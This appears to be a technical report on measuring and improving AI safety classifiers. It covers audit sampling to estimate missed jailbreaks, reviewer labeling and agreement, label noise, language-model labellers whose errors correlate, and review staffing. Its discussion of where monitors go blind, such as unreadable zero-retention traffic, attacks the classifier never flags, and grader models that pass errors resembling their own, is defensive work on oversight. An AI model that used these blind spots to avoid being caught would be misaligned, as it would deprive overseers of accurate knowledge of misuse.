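Police departments that use software to decide where to patrol face a similar loop, because patrols find crime only where they go. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop as an urn of coloured balls. Red balls represent past crime records from area A, and black balls represent those from area B. Each day the department draws a ball, sends the patrol to that area and puts the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

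When the two areas have the same crime rate, the urn doesn't reliably settle on an even split. If it starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. When the rates differ even slightly, the urn eventually sends all patrols to the area with the higher rate, because each extra record from that area leads to more visits, which produce more records. With a 10% chance of finding crime in A and 11% in B, all patrols end up in B, whereas a fair division would send about 48% to A and 52% to B.

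This urn model would describe a provider that divided its reviewers' hours among categories of harm according to last month's confirmed cases. Fraud could take review time away from self-harm only because reviewers had found a little more fraud at the start.

The correction is to discount records from places that patrols visit often. Suppose patrols spend 90 days in A and 10 in B, and both areas have a 10% crime rate. On average, they will find nine crimes in A and one in B. If the department keeps each record from A with a probability of 10% and each record from B with a probability of 90%, it will keep an average of 0.9 records from each area, matching their equal crime rates. Ensign and colleagues proved that the urn then converges to the true ratio. They note that the method is closely related to the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, the standard form of inverse-probability weighting in survey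 statistics. The correction also worked in simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing program, with data from Oakland.

Adding residents' crime reports, which don't depend on where the police go, reduced the error but didn't remove it, even under the generous assumption that residents report crime at its true rate. User reports may fill the gap left by flags even less well, because people who have just jailbroken a model don't reliably report it.

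In the urn model, chance decides where the patrol goes, so both areas always have some prospect of a visit. A flagging threshold, however, sends no conversations that score below it for review, and the correction needs at least a few records from that group to work.

Credit-card fraud is closer in practice. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, which Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues wrote with the help of a company that runs a fraud-detection system, describes how a real one works. A classifier scores authorised payments, investigators phone the cardholders behind the riskiest few, and what they learn becomes new training data. Nobody checks the other payments. If the cardholder doesn't dispute a payment within a certain time, the system treats it as genuine in training.

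So fraud that nobody noticed enters the training data as honest spending, just as type B would if the invented service treated unflagged conversations as harmless. Because the investigators' answers and the late labels differ so much, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each and combined the scores. They report that this worked well on more than 75 million transactions.

Some of the banks' late labels come from cardholders who read their statements and complain, so a bank can learn about many of its misses by waiting a month. AI providers mostly lack such reports. A victim of an AI-written scam doesn't know which conversation produced it, and if someone has extracted instructions for a weapon, there may be no victim yet. AI providers therefore have to search for the conversations their classifiers missed.

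Reviewing low-risk cases also leaves less time for catching probable violations. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes this tradeoff in fraud detection, where investigators need good alerts now but the system needs to stay accurate in the long run. Each call investigators make about a low-risk payment takes the place of a call about a probable fraud.

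### How much a real moderation system missed

The social network Bluesky publishes both its posts and its moderation decisions, which makes it possible to compare the two from outside. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, used this to build ModerationBench, a set of 4,000 posts. Two of the team judged each post against Bluesky's policy, and a third settled disagreements. A quarter of the posts came from verified organisations, and they found none of those unsafe. The other three groups, of 1,000 posts each, are more revealing:

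| Posts | Unsafe according to the team | Recall of Bluesky's system | Recall of Gemini 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.7% | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| Moderated by Bluesky | 83.7% | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Unmoderated but similar to moderated posts | 34.6% | 0 | 0.87 |

Bluesky has the same problem as the invented service. Its system has perfect recall on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, but it catches only about one in eight unsafe posts in a random sample (a recall of 0.12). That estimate is rough because the sample contained only about 27 unsafe posts, but a good system would be very unlikely to score this low.

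Google's Gemini 3.5 wasn't used to choose the posts, so it provides a fairer test of how flags mislead. Its recall also falls, from 0.97 to 0.67. The posts a moderation system catches seem to be easier than the ones it misses, so a test set made of one system's flags will overstate other systems' recall too. Part of the drop may come from the mix of posts, since Majumdar and colleagues balanced the moderated group across nine labels. That balancing also means the 83.7% isn't the precision of Bluesky's everyday decisions.

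The third group suggests a low-effort way to find misses. The team took the unmoderated posts closest in meaning to the moderated ones, and 34.6% turned out to be unsafe, about 13 times the rate in random posts. A provider could similarly search its unflagged traffic for conversations close in meaning to confirmed cases. But this method finds only misses that resemble known harm, and it doesn't show how many there are in total. Because the team picked the closest posts instead of drawing posts with known probabilities, the 34.6% can't be scaled up to the whole network.

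### Estimating recall with an audit sample

An audit sample removes the blind spot by giving every conversation, flagged or not, a known, nonzero chance of review. For each harmful conversation that reviewers find, the provider adds 1/π to a running total, where π is that conversation's chance of review. The final total is an unbiased estimate of the number of harmful conversations, even if the chances differ between conversations.

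The obvious design is to review a random sample of the unflagged traffic, but this takes a lot of reading and gives an imprecise estimate. The invented service has 997,187 unflagged conversations a day, of which 185 are harmful. If reviewers read 10,000 of them at random, they can expect to find about two harmful ones. Each find represents roughly 100 missed conversations, so two finds give an estimate of 199 missed conversations and a recall of 80%, which is very close to the truth. However, there is about a one in six chance that reviewers find none, which would put recall at 100%, and about a one in eight chance that they find four or more, which would put it at 67% or lower. Even with two finds, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24 to 720 missed conversations.

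An offline monitor can improve matters by saying where to look. Suppose the provider ranks the unflagged conversations by the monitor's score, and the top 1%, or 9,972 conversations, contains 70% of the misses. Reviewers read 1,000 random conversations from this top group and 5,000 from the rest:

| Part of the traffic | Conversations | Reviewed | Harmful found | Each counts as | Estimated harmful |
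|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,813 | 2,813 | 815 | 1 | 815 |
| Unflagged, monitor's top 1% | 9,972 | 1,000 | 13 | 10 | 130 |
| Unflagged, the rest | 987,215 | 5,000 | 0 | 197 | 0 |

The audit estimates 130 missed conversations, for a recall of 86%. That recall is a little too high, because the rest of the traffic contains about 55 more missed conversations. With only 5,000 draws from nearly a million conversations, reviewers have a 75% chance of finding none of them. If they do find one, it counts as 197 missed conversations, and the estimated recall drops to 71%. The estimates are right on average over many audits, but the estimate from any single audit is likely to be off.

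So the provider should report a range as well. If the true rate is p, the probability that reviewers find nothing in n random draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. Here the limit is 3 in 5,000, or 0.06%, which allows up to about 592 more misses across 987,215 conversations. Recall could then be as low as 815 out of 1,537, or 53%. The 13 finds are uncertain too, so the actual lower limit on recall is slightly below that.

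The monitor did little to improve this worst case, which is about the same as with the plain random sample, although reviewers read 4,000 fewer conversations. Its main benefit is more examples. It found thirteen harmful conversations that the live classifier missed. If the monitor finds both types equally well, around seven of these are type B, which is more new type B examples than a whole day's flags provide.

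However, the monitor might not find both types equally well. If it shares the live classifier's weakness, its top 1% could contain all 90 of the missed type A conversations and only about 40 of type B. The remaining misses would all be type B, in the part of the traffic where reviewers found nothing. The assumption that the top 1% contains 70% of the misses may also be optimistic. Claude's self-assessment did only slightly better than that at a similar rate of false flags, even though easy cases that a live classifier would have caught improved its result.

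The only way to raise the floor is to read more of the unflagged conversations. To lower the maximum possible number of misses from 592 to 100, reviewers would need to read about 30,000 random conversations without finding a harmful one. That is more than the invented service flags in ten days. If there were actually 55 misses, reviewers would probably find one or two of them, and the bound would be looser. Because harmful conversations are so rare in these samples, a reviewer who mislabels even one harmless conversation in a thousand will also produce more false finds than real ones.

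A more refined design uses both the groups and the monitor's score for each conversation. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) tested this at Amazon in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*. They split the cases into groups, drew suspicious cases more often within each group and used weights to correct for this. On a set of handwritten digits, random sampling would have needed about nine times as many labels to estimate the error as precisely as 100 labels chosen this way. On a small breast cancer dataset, drawing by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but adding the groups gave a 65% gain over it.

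The method can do worse than simpler designs when the scores are misleading, as it did on another set of digits. A type B conversation that the monitor scores as perfectly safe would have a tiny chance of selection and an enormous weight, so finding one would distort the estimate. Misses are also more than 20 times rarer in the invented service's unflagged traffic (0.019%) than the rarest errors that Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested (0.44% of cases).

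A provider can save effort by pooling audits over time. Auditing a thousand random conversations a day gives 30,000 in a month, but some of that evidence is then a month old. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proved that no record of past audits can guarantee anything about today's error rate without an assumption about how fast it can change, because the same record is consistent with all of today's unchecked decisions being right or all of them being wrong.

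Deng makes the assumption explicit. The company sets a maximum daily change in the miss rate in advance, multiplies it by the average age of its labels, and adds the result to the bound. If the invented service allowed the miss rate to rise by 0.001 percentage points a day, and its labels were ten days old on average, the bound of 0.06% would become 0.07%, or 691 conversations instead of 592. The company can't set the maximum by watching the classifier's scores, because a new attack may not change them. An attacker who finds a working jailbreak and shares it can also make the miss rate rise faster than any limit that seemed reasonable the week before.

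Random audits find almost no examples of the worst harms. If one conversation in a million is a serious attempt to build a biological weapon, reviewers reading 1,000 conversations a day would expect to see one about every three years. Providers need investigations and deliberate test attacks to find examples of these harms. Audits are much better at showing that the classifier is missing a common kind of misuse.

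Weights also cannot correct for conversations that nobody can read, such as unflagged zero-retention traffic and anything under EFS, because those conversations can never be selected. If attackers prefer that traffic, true recall is lower than the estimate.

### The cost of exploring

To learn whether rejected applicants would repay, a lender has to give some of them loans. Kilbertus and colleagues recommend "exploring" policies, which give every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance, and show that these make it possible to learn the best rule. Chien and colleagues agree that randomisation works, but worry that it can harm the people selected. Someone who gets a loan at random and can't repay it ends up with damaged credit, and a patient chosen at random for a test may go through an unnecessary procedure.

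Whether exploration is worthwhile depends on how much future gains count. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, studied a simplified case in which all applicants look alike and have the same unknown chance of success. If later gains count for less than present ones, the best policy is to accept applicants until the results look bad enough, then stop for good. This can happen after a run of bad luck, and the mistake is then never discovered. If only the long-run average matters, the best policy always accepts some applicants, however bad the results so far. Wei's model assumes a fixed success rate, but attackers change their methods, which gives a safety team a further reason to keep auditing even after months of finding nothing.

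Safety classifiers can avoid much of this downside because a conversation can be labeled whatever the classifier decided. A bank that refuses a loan will never know whether the applicant would have repaid it, but a provider can still read a conversation that its classifier let through, as long as it has kept the text. Reviewing the conversation later doesn't expose anyone to a new risk. The provider can therefore sample low-scoring conversations silently, without lowering its threshold or blocking anyone at random.

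Reading conversations afterwards doesn't undo the harm done by those that got through. If one of the 185 misses gave someone working malware, reviewers will find it too late to prevent that, although the provider can still ban the account and train on the example. The audit also reduces the privacy of people who are almost all innocent. The 5,000 conversations drawn from the rest of the traffic are very likely all harmless chats that their authors didn't expect a stranger to read.

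The lender's dilemma does apply to requests that a classifier blocks before the main model answers. Reviewers can judge the request, but they can't tell whether the model would have refused on its own or given a useless answer, because no answer exists. The provider could find out by letting a random share of blocked requests through, which carries little risk for spam or crude insults but would be reckless for a request about nerve agents. It could instead generate the answer internally, show it only to a reviewer, and send the user the usual refusal.

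## How reviewers label conversations and how their errors are found

The audit estimates in the previous section treat every label as correct, but reviewers make mistakes. Good procedures prevent some of these mistakes, and several kinds of check can find some of the rest.

### Turning a policy into labels

A reviewer applying a policy that forbids "promoting self-harm" has to guess how to label a sad poem or a nurse's question. Markov and colleagues found that vague instructions made reviewers rely on their own judgement, and that the classifier learned poorly from the resulting inconsistent labels. They divided their policy into categories that overlapped as little as possible, then divided those into subcategories, some for permitted content. Under hate, for example, reviewers could label a text as a neutral mention of a group, or as a hateful remark quoted in order to comment on it. The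 subcategories reduced disagreement between reviewers, and the instructions also included many borderline examples.

Even a rule that looks precise can need a lot of explanation. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how TikTok labels videos that may break its rules. A language model often misapplied the 26-word definition of "light cleavage exposure" because it was so abstract, and the expanded version is nearly 1,000 words long.

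Policies can also leave unclear what counts as a violation. Suppose a user asks for help with a burglary and the model replies that it would be glad to help, but gives no instructions. If the policy doesn't mention such replies, two reviewers could label this one differently without either being wrong. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) tested a policy that treats such a reply as a violation. Two of the three classifiers in the study had been trained only on rules about harmful content. On one dataset, their recall was about 12 percentage points lower for this rule than for the rules they had been trained on.

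Reviewers need to see both the prompt and the reply, and to label them separately. In *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), annotators chose between allowing, warning, asking for more information and refusing. When a reply safely refuses a harmful request, the request is labelled "refuse" and the reply "allow". Training labels should also be based on what the classifier will be able to read. If a reviewer marks an innocent-looking question as harmful because of account history the classifier can't see, the classifier can't learn properly from that example.

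Reviewers should not see the classifier's score or anyone else's label. In *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026), six students relabelled difficult prompts from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, under this rule. For each prompt, a student wrote one sentence on what the user wanted, then chose one of four labels ranging from "completely safe" to "completely harmful". The median label took 57 seconds. The team discarded 11% of the labels, mainly because students had marked the prompts as too ambiguous to judge.

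Before the main work, all six students labelled the same 30 prompts, and the team then finalised the instructions. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) describes a stricter form of this calibration, in which three experts independently labelled 50 samples and then discussed them until they agreed on every ambiguous case. Markov's team regularly held such sessions on cases where outside reviewers and the company's own auditors had disagreed.

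One training session is rarely enough for annotators, because the rules change. TikTok often updates its guidelines monthly and has to retrain its annotators each time. These updates may also make existing labels wrong. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) explains that Pinterest links every label to a fixed version of the policy. Engineers can then find the old labels that a new rule affects.

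### Second opinions and experts

TikTok uses a single annotator for rules that are easy to apply, such as the one on clickbait, and quality staff recheck a random sample. For more subjective rules, such as the one on sexually suggestive content, two people label each video independently and a third decides when they disagree.

He and colleagues used a more elaborate procedure. Two annotators labelled each example and a language model assessed it separately, so a case could go to adjudication even when both annotators agreed. A lead adjudicator and another model then proposed resolutions, and three people who had not worked on the case voted on them without knowing the source of each.

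If each reviewer is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three is wrong only 0.7% of the time. Real errors are not fully independent, but extra votes still help. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) compared Pinterest's reviewers with specialists using the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). In two policy areas, the majority of three reviewers scored 3.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher than a single reviewer.

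Having more reviewers vote on a label doesn't make up for a lack of expertise. Three general reviewers may all mistake a dangerous question about growing a virus for routine coursework. Pinterest has specialists decide the labels for a "golden set" of examples, and it measures other reviewers and language models against that set. Specialists are too few to label everything, so in a field like biology, a provider could send them every case that general reviewers find harmful or uncertain, plus a random sample of those they find harmless.

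### Why reviewers disagree

When two reviewers disagree, a third vote settles the label but doesn't show why they disagreed. The cause may be carelessness, an unclear rule or a real difference of judgement, and each needs a different response.

A careless reviewer might miss a line near the end of a long conversation, perhaps because they are tired or because harmful cases are rare. Rereading the conversation usually fixes the label, but rewriting the labeling rule doesn't help. One way to detect carelessness is to show reviewers some of the same conversations a few weeks later and count how often they give a different label.

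When a rule is unclear, reviewers may each apply it consistently but repeatedly disagree about the same kind of case. The policy team then needs to rewrite the rule and have the affected examples relabelled. Asking reviewers which rule they applied can expose the problem. Majumdar and colleagues asked this of two language models that labelled Bluesky posts. The rules the models cited had a rank correlation of 0.82 when they gave the same label and 0.58 when they gave different labels. If one model labelled a post as rude and the other as safe, the first tended to cite the definition of rudeness and the second its exceptions. A policy writer could resolve such disagreements by stating when the exceptions apply.

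Reviewers may also interpret the rule and the facts the same way and still disagree, for example over whether a comedy sketch demeans refugees. More training might produce agreement, but only by teaching everyone one side's answer. The policy's owner can openly choose which answer to teach, or engineers can keep the disagreement in the data by giving a case that three of five reviewers found harmful a training target of 0.6 instead of 1.

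### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of conversations to which two reviewers give the same label. It is often high by chance. Two people who each labelled a random 5% of conversations harmful, without reading any of them, would agree 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two reviewers label 200 conversations from a review queue and 200 from a sample with much less harm:

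| | Review queue | Mostly harmless sample |
|---|---|---|
| Both label it harmful | 50 | 2 |
| Only the first reviewer does | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second reviewer does | 10 | 10 |
| Both label it harmless | 130 | 178 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 58% | 88.7% |
| Kappa | 0.76 | 0.11 |

In the queue, each reviewer labels 60 of the 200 conversations, or 30%, as harmful. By chance, both would choose "harmful" 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and "harmless" 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so they would agree 58% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.76. In the other sample, the reviewers agree just as often, but almost entirely on harmless conversations. Each labels 12 conversations as harmful, and they have only two of these in common.

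In real data, too, reviewers can agree more often and still have a lower kappa. *CourtGuard* (2026) had three people label replies to jailbreaks and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two reviewers. They were unanimous on 92% of replies to one set of jailbreaks, with a kappa of 0.53, and on 83% of replies to another, with a kappa of 0.77.

Recent safety datasets report these figures:

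| Source | Task | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Majumdar and colleagues | Social media posts, safe or unsafe | 0.81 |
| *CourtGuard* | Model replies, average over nine datasets | 0.79 |
| He and colleagues | Requests and replies, four possible actions | 0.76 |
| Ferrao and colleagues | Difficult prompts, safe or harmful | 0.55 |

The lowest figure may reflect the difficulty of the prompts rather than poor work by Ferrao's students. The team had chosen prompts that a group of classifiers scored between 0.35 and 0.65, much as active learning picks the cases a classifier is least sure about. A provider that uses active learning should expect its reviewers to disagree more on those cases than on ordinary traffic.

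High agreement between reviewers doesn't prove that their labels are right. Tian and colleagues compare kappa, which measures agreement, with accuracy on the golden set. Low kappa points to an ambiguous policy or ineffective training. High kappa with low accuracy means that reviewers share a misunderstanding and all need retraining on that point.

### Auditing the labels

Markov's team first considered measuring how often reviewers agreed with an auditor on randomly chosen samples. Like a classifier's accuracy, this agreement rate is uninformative when harm is rare, because a reviewer who never used the self-harm label would still agree with the auditor 99.96% of the time.

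For each category, the team picked 10 random samples that reviewers had labelled as undesired and 10 that the classifier had scored above 50%. An auditor labelled all 20, and the team calculated the reviewers' F1 score, treating the auditor's labels as correct. The first 10 samples show how often reviewers applied the label wrongly, and the other 10 can reveal harmful samples they missed.

Suppose the auditor confirms 8 of the first 10 harmful labels. In the other group, the auditor finds 6 harmful samples, and reviewers had labelled 5 of them as harmful, with no false positives. Across both groups, the reviewers have 13 correct harmful labels, 2 false ones and 1 miss, which gives a precision of 13/15, a recall of 13/14 and an F1 score of 0.90. Each category has its own score, so managers can see which part of the policy to retrain reviewers on.

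Twenty samples is very few. If one in five of the reviewers' harmful labels is wrong, all ten in the first group will still be right about 11% of the time. The audit also covers missed harm only among conversations the classifier scored high. A harmful conversation that the reviewer labeled harmless and the classifier scored low can't enter either group, so the recall figure is probably too high.

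The team used a second check to find individual mistakes:

1. They split the training data into two halves and trained a separate model on each.
2. Each model scored the half it had not seen.
3. Where the model's prediction differed from the existing label, they marked the sample as suspect.
4. An auditor checked a random portion of the suspect samples. If more than 30% of those had wrong labels, reviewers relabelled all the suspect samples.

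This works well for scattered mistakes because a wrong label stands out against many correct labels on similar examples. It works badly when reviewers consistently make the same mistake, since both halves contain it and both models learn it. A correct label can also look suspect if the example is unusual. In the invented service, a reviewer who correctly labels one of the first type B attacks would probably disagree with both models. People therefore need to make the final decision, as they did in Markov's procedure.

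### What a 5% error rate does

Suppose reviewers have 95% sensitivity, meaning that they label 95% of harmful conversations as harmful, and 95% specificity, meaning that they label 95% of harmless ones as harmless. The effect depends on where the conversations come from:

| | Flagged queue | Random unflagged sample |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 2,813 | 10,000 |
| Harmful | 815 | about 2 |
| Harmful and labelled harmful | 774 | about 2 |
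| Harmless but labelled harmful | 100 | 500 |
| Share of harmful labels that are wrong | 11% | over 99% |

The reviewers are equally good in both columns, but the unflagged sample contains about 5,000 harmless conversations for every harmful one. If the provider assumed these labels were all correct, it would estimate that the classifier misses about 50,000 harmful conversations a day instead of 185, and that its recall is below 2% instead of 81.5%.

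If reviewers mislabeled about two in every 10,000 harmless conversations as harmful, about half of the harmful labels in the unflagged sample would be wrong. Dobi and colleagues make the same point about Pinterest. If 0.1% of content violates policy, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detected violations false.

Rereading helps a lot and takes little work, because only the conversations labeled harmful need it. A second reviewer with the same error rate would read about 502 conversations and reduce the false labels from 500 to 25. A third would read the remaining 27 and leave one or two false labels alongside the one or two real cases. These figures assume that reviewers' errors are independent, but a medical question that alarms one reviewer will probably alarm the next, so an expert should make the last check.

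A provider can also correct the total without finding the individual mistakes. The Rogan–Gladen formula, which comes from medical screening, estimates the true prevalence as

θ = (m − f) / (r − f)

where m is the share of conversations labelled harmful, f is the reviewers' false positive rate and r is their sensitivity. In the flagged queue, m is 31.1%, so the formula gives (0.311 − 0.05) / 0.90, or 29%, which is the true figure.

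For the unflagged sample, the formula requires knowing f more precisely than is realistic. If f is really 5% but the provider thinks it is 4.9%, the estimate rises from 185 missed conversations a day to about 1,300. If the provider thinks it is 5.1%, the estimate is negative. Measuring a small f requires checking many harmless examples, so Pinterest sizes its validation sets according to how many harmless examples it needs. It draws these sets from the same weighted random sample it uses to measure prevalence, because error rates measured on conveniently chosen examples may not apply to real traffic.

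### What wrong labels do to the classifier

Random errors are surprisingly easy for a classifier to tolerate. If reviewers' error rates don't depend on what a conversation contains, a classifier with enough data learns the score

f + (r − f) × P(harmful | X)

where X is the conversation. With the rates above, this is 0.05 + 0.90 × P(harmful | X). A conversation more likely to be harmful still gets a higher score, so engineers can adjust the threshold, or apply the Rogan–Gladen formula to the scores. They pay for the noise mainly by needing more data.

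Reviewers' errors do more damage when the old classifier makes the same ones. Suppose reviewers can see its score and trust it, and so label only 5% of type B attacks as harmful. For type B, r is 0.05, the same as f, so the formula gives a score of 0.05 however certain the harm is, and harmless conversations get the same score. More data won't separate type B attacks from harmless conversations, and neither will a correction based on the reviewers' average error rates. If the test labels contain the same mistake, a new version that does catch type B will appear to raise false alarms.

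*AICompanionBench* (2026) shows how labels can become less independent of the models they are used to test. A trained annotator first labelled about 2,100 conversations between people and AI companions. Agreement with six language models was moderate (kappa = 0.59). The annotator then revised the labels using the models' predictions as a reference. The revision may well have corrected some errors, but the annotator may also have adopted some of the models' mistakes, which makes the final labels a weaker test of those models.

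Experiments with noisy labels give mixed results. Markov and colleagues generated twice as many synthetic examples as their labelled dataset contained, and labelled each according to what they had asked a model to write. Adding these examples made the classifier worse. They suspected the noise mattered because they already had a large, well-labelled dataset, whereas earlier studies that found a benefit had started with little data.

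When Ferrao's students relabelled the WildGuardMix prompts, 27.5% of the labels changed. Training on the new labels instead of the old ones, with everything else the same, raised the average F1 score only from 0.800 to 0.811. Adding the students' descriptions of what users wanted raised it to 0.822. The gain from relabelling was small partly because many of the chosen prompts were borderline, so some of the old labels were probably defensible.

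Besides relabelling suspect examples, engineers can give more weight to labels from reviewers with a better record on the golden set. This also works best against individual mistakes. If everyone misunderstands a rule, including the people who built the golden set, the weights will favour the reviewers who share the misunderstanding.

### Language models as labellers

Language models now do much of the labelling at some companies. TikTok uses model-written labels to help train its live classifiers, and this has reduced human labelling by 27% for sexually suggestive content, 52% for clickbait and 85% for misleading promotions. Pinterest uses a model to measure how common violations are, and estimates that each of the model's labels costs about 95% less than a human one.

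Tian and colleagues found that models were about as good as one non-expert reviewer but not as good as specialists. Dobi and colleagues broke this down by model. In one policy area, the results differed from a single reviewer's by these numbers of percentage points:

| Labeller | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three human reviewers, majority | +3.3 | −1.9 | +3.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +0.2 |
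| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | −8.0 | −2.7 | −3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −8.8 |
| Three model labels, majority | −5.0 | −2.7 | −1.8 |

These models are no longer the latest, and Pinterest had written its prompts to keep false positives low, which probably lowered recall somewhat. Still, the 18-point spread in recall suggests that switching to another good model could change the training labels considerably, so a provider should test each new version on its golden set first.

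Models label clear cases best. Sandoval and Topcu used GPT-5-Nano to apply a written policy to two public datasets, and its labels agreed with the human ones, with kappas of 0.84 and 0.77. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, the older GPT-4o agreed with people at a kappa of 0.71 on harmful instructions but 0.56 on ambiguous prompts. In *BabelSafe* (2026), which covered 13 language settings, people's judgements matched model-written labels 88.1% of the time for simple requests and 72.6% for replies.

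Conversations in specialist fields are harder to label. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a model with two experts on whether a counsellor's replies were harmful. Agreement was between 78% and 87%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only between 0.33 and 0.39. Error rates also vary by language. At TikTok, a model's false positive rate for sexually suggestive videos was 13.2% in its worst language group, compared with 8.6% overall.

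Models, like human reviewers, are less precise when harm is rare. Majumdar and colleagues found that Gemini 3.5 had a precision of 0.88 on Bluesky posts that the platform had already moderated, but 0.55 on random posts, of which 2.7% were unsafe. This works out to wrongly flagging about 1.5% of safe posts. At that rate, over 99% of the conversations it labeled harmful in the invented service's unflagged traffic would be harmless.

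In the same study, giving models the specific rules as well as the category names roughly halved the share of posts they flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Llama Guard, a model built for safety classification, had an F1 of 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general model it came from. Giving it Bluesky's full policy didn't close the gap. Training on one policy seems to have made it less able to apply another, so an existing safety classifier may be a poor choice for labelling under new rules.

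### When models share mistakes

TikTok decided against using a majority vote among several models to catch a model's errors, because a second or third model usually repeated the first one's label. It accepts a model's label automatically only when the model is very confident, and quality staff check a sample of those labels. Otherwise, people label the video too, and the model's label can be part of a majority only if at least one person agrees with it.

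Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much independent information several models provide. They asked models which of two answers was better and compared the choices with trusted labels. If n models have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they are worth roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten small open-weight judges (five models, each with two prompts) had a correlation of 0.21, which made them worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate on a general test, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three were worth only 1.4 independent models, and they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as chance would predict.

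On a safety dataset, the correlation for these three was 0.60. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less than the 71% average for a single model. The task was to choose the better of two answers, so the exact figures may differ for labelling a conversation harmful.

Leading models from different companies made errors that were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models, so using several companies didn't solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that language models shared errors with a different type of grading model, even with each company's more capable version. Hossain and colleagues got more independent information by combining strong and weak models, but a majority vote of the three leading models alone was still the most accurate on the general test.

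Models also often disagree with each other. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), pairs of automated safety judges had kappas between 0.47 and 0.66, and each judge was more sensitive to certain kinds of harm. Having people review those disagreements is worthwhile, but it won't reveal the mistakes that all the models make.

The risk is greatest when the labeller and the classifier are related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models as graders of other models' answers. Each grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company or family, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. A safety classifier is usually smaller and weaker than the model that labels its data. If both come from one family and both classify type B as harmless, the labels will teach the classifier to miss type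 B, and the test will count each miss as correct. In the extreme case, known as self-training, the classifier learns from its own labels.

The most direct protection is a set of examples that people label without seeing any model's answer. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to estimate each model's accuracy and find errors the models share. He and colleagues checked their grading model by having two people judge 150 answers without seeing its labels. Agreement ranged from 80% to 92%, with kappas between 0.61 and 0.83. For a safety classifier, the trusted set should include conversations that every model labelled harmless, drawn partly at random and partly from investigations and newly reported jailbreaks.

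## How much review the loop needs and what overload does

A provider that uses language models for most of its labelling still needs people to label the trusted examples and the uncertain cases. The number of people depends on how many conversations the classifier flags, how long each one takes to read and how many reviewers judge it.

### From flags to staff

The invented service flags 2,813 conversations a day. At three minutes each, reading them takes 141 hours, or about 23 reviewers with six productive hours each. Flags arrive at weekends too, so if reviewers work five days a week, the service needs to employ about 33. If two people label every case and a third settles the 10% on which they disagree, the number needed each day rises from 23 to 49.

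False flags account for most of the work. If the false positive rate doubles from 0.2% to 0.4%, the queue grows to 4,811 cases and needs about 40 reviewers, who find the same 815 harmful conversations as before.

The three-minute figure is only an assumption. Social media moderators work faster. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) cites a report of 600 to 800 items in an eight-hour shift, or 36 to 48 seconds each. Transcripts of AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, take much longer. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), reviewers spent 8 to 12 minutes on each one. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), three data scientists needed about 20 minutes for a customer service transcript and 30 for a coding one, although they checked only the errors that a model had already flagged. According to *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent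 Evaluation* (2026), an evaluator of voice agents reviewed 10 to 15 conversations in a six-hour day, compared with 120 at three minutes each. *TRAIL* (2025) reports a total of nearly two hours per transcript, including four rounds of verification.

These people were looking for agents' mistakes rather than misuse. A safety reviewer who finds stolen passwords on the first page can stop there, but may have to read a harmless transcript to the end. Suppose a tenth of the service's flags are agent transcripts that take 30 minutes each. Those 281 cases would take 141 hours to review, as long as the whole queue took before, and the service would now need about 45 reviewers.

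The extra time doesn't guarantee a reliable label. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), graduate students searched long transcripts for the step that had caused an agent to fail. Pairs of students chose the same step only 40% of the time, and 38% of pairs chose steps more than 20 apart. A provider that wants labels for individual steps can expect much more disagreement than it gets on short chats.

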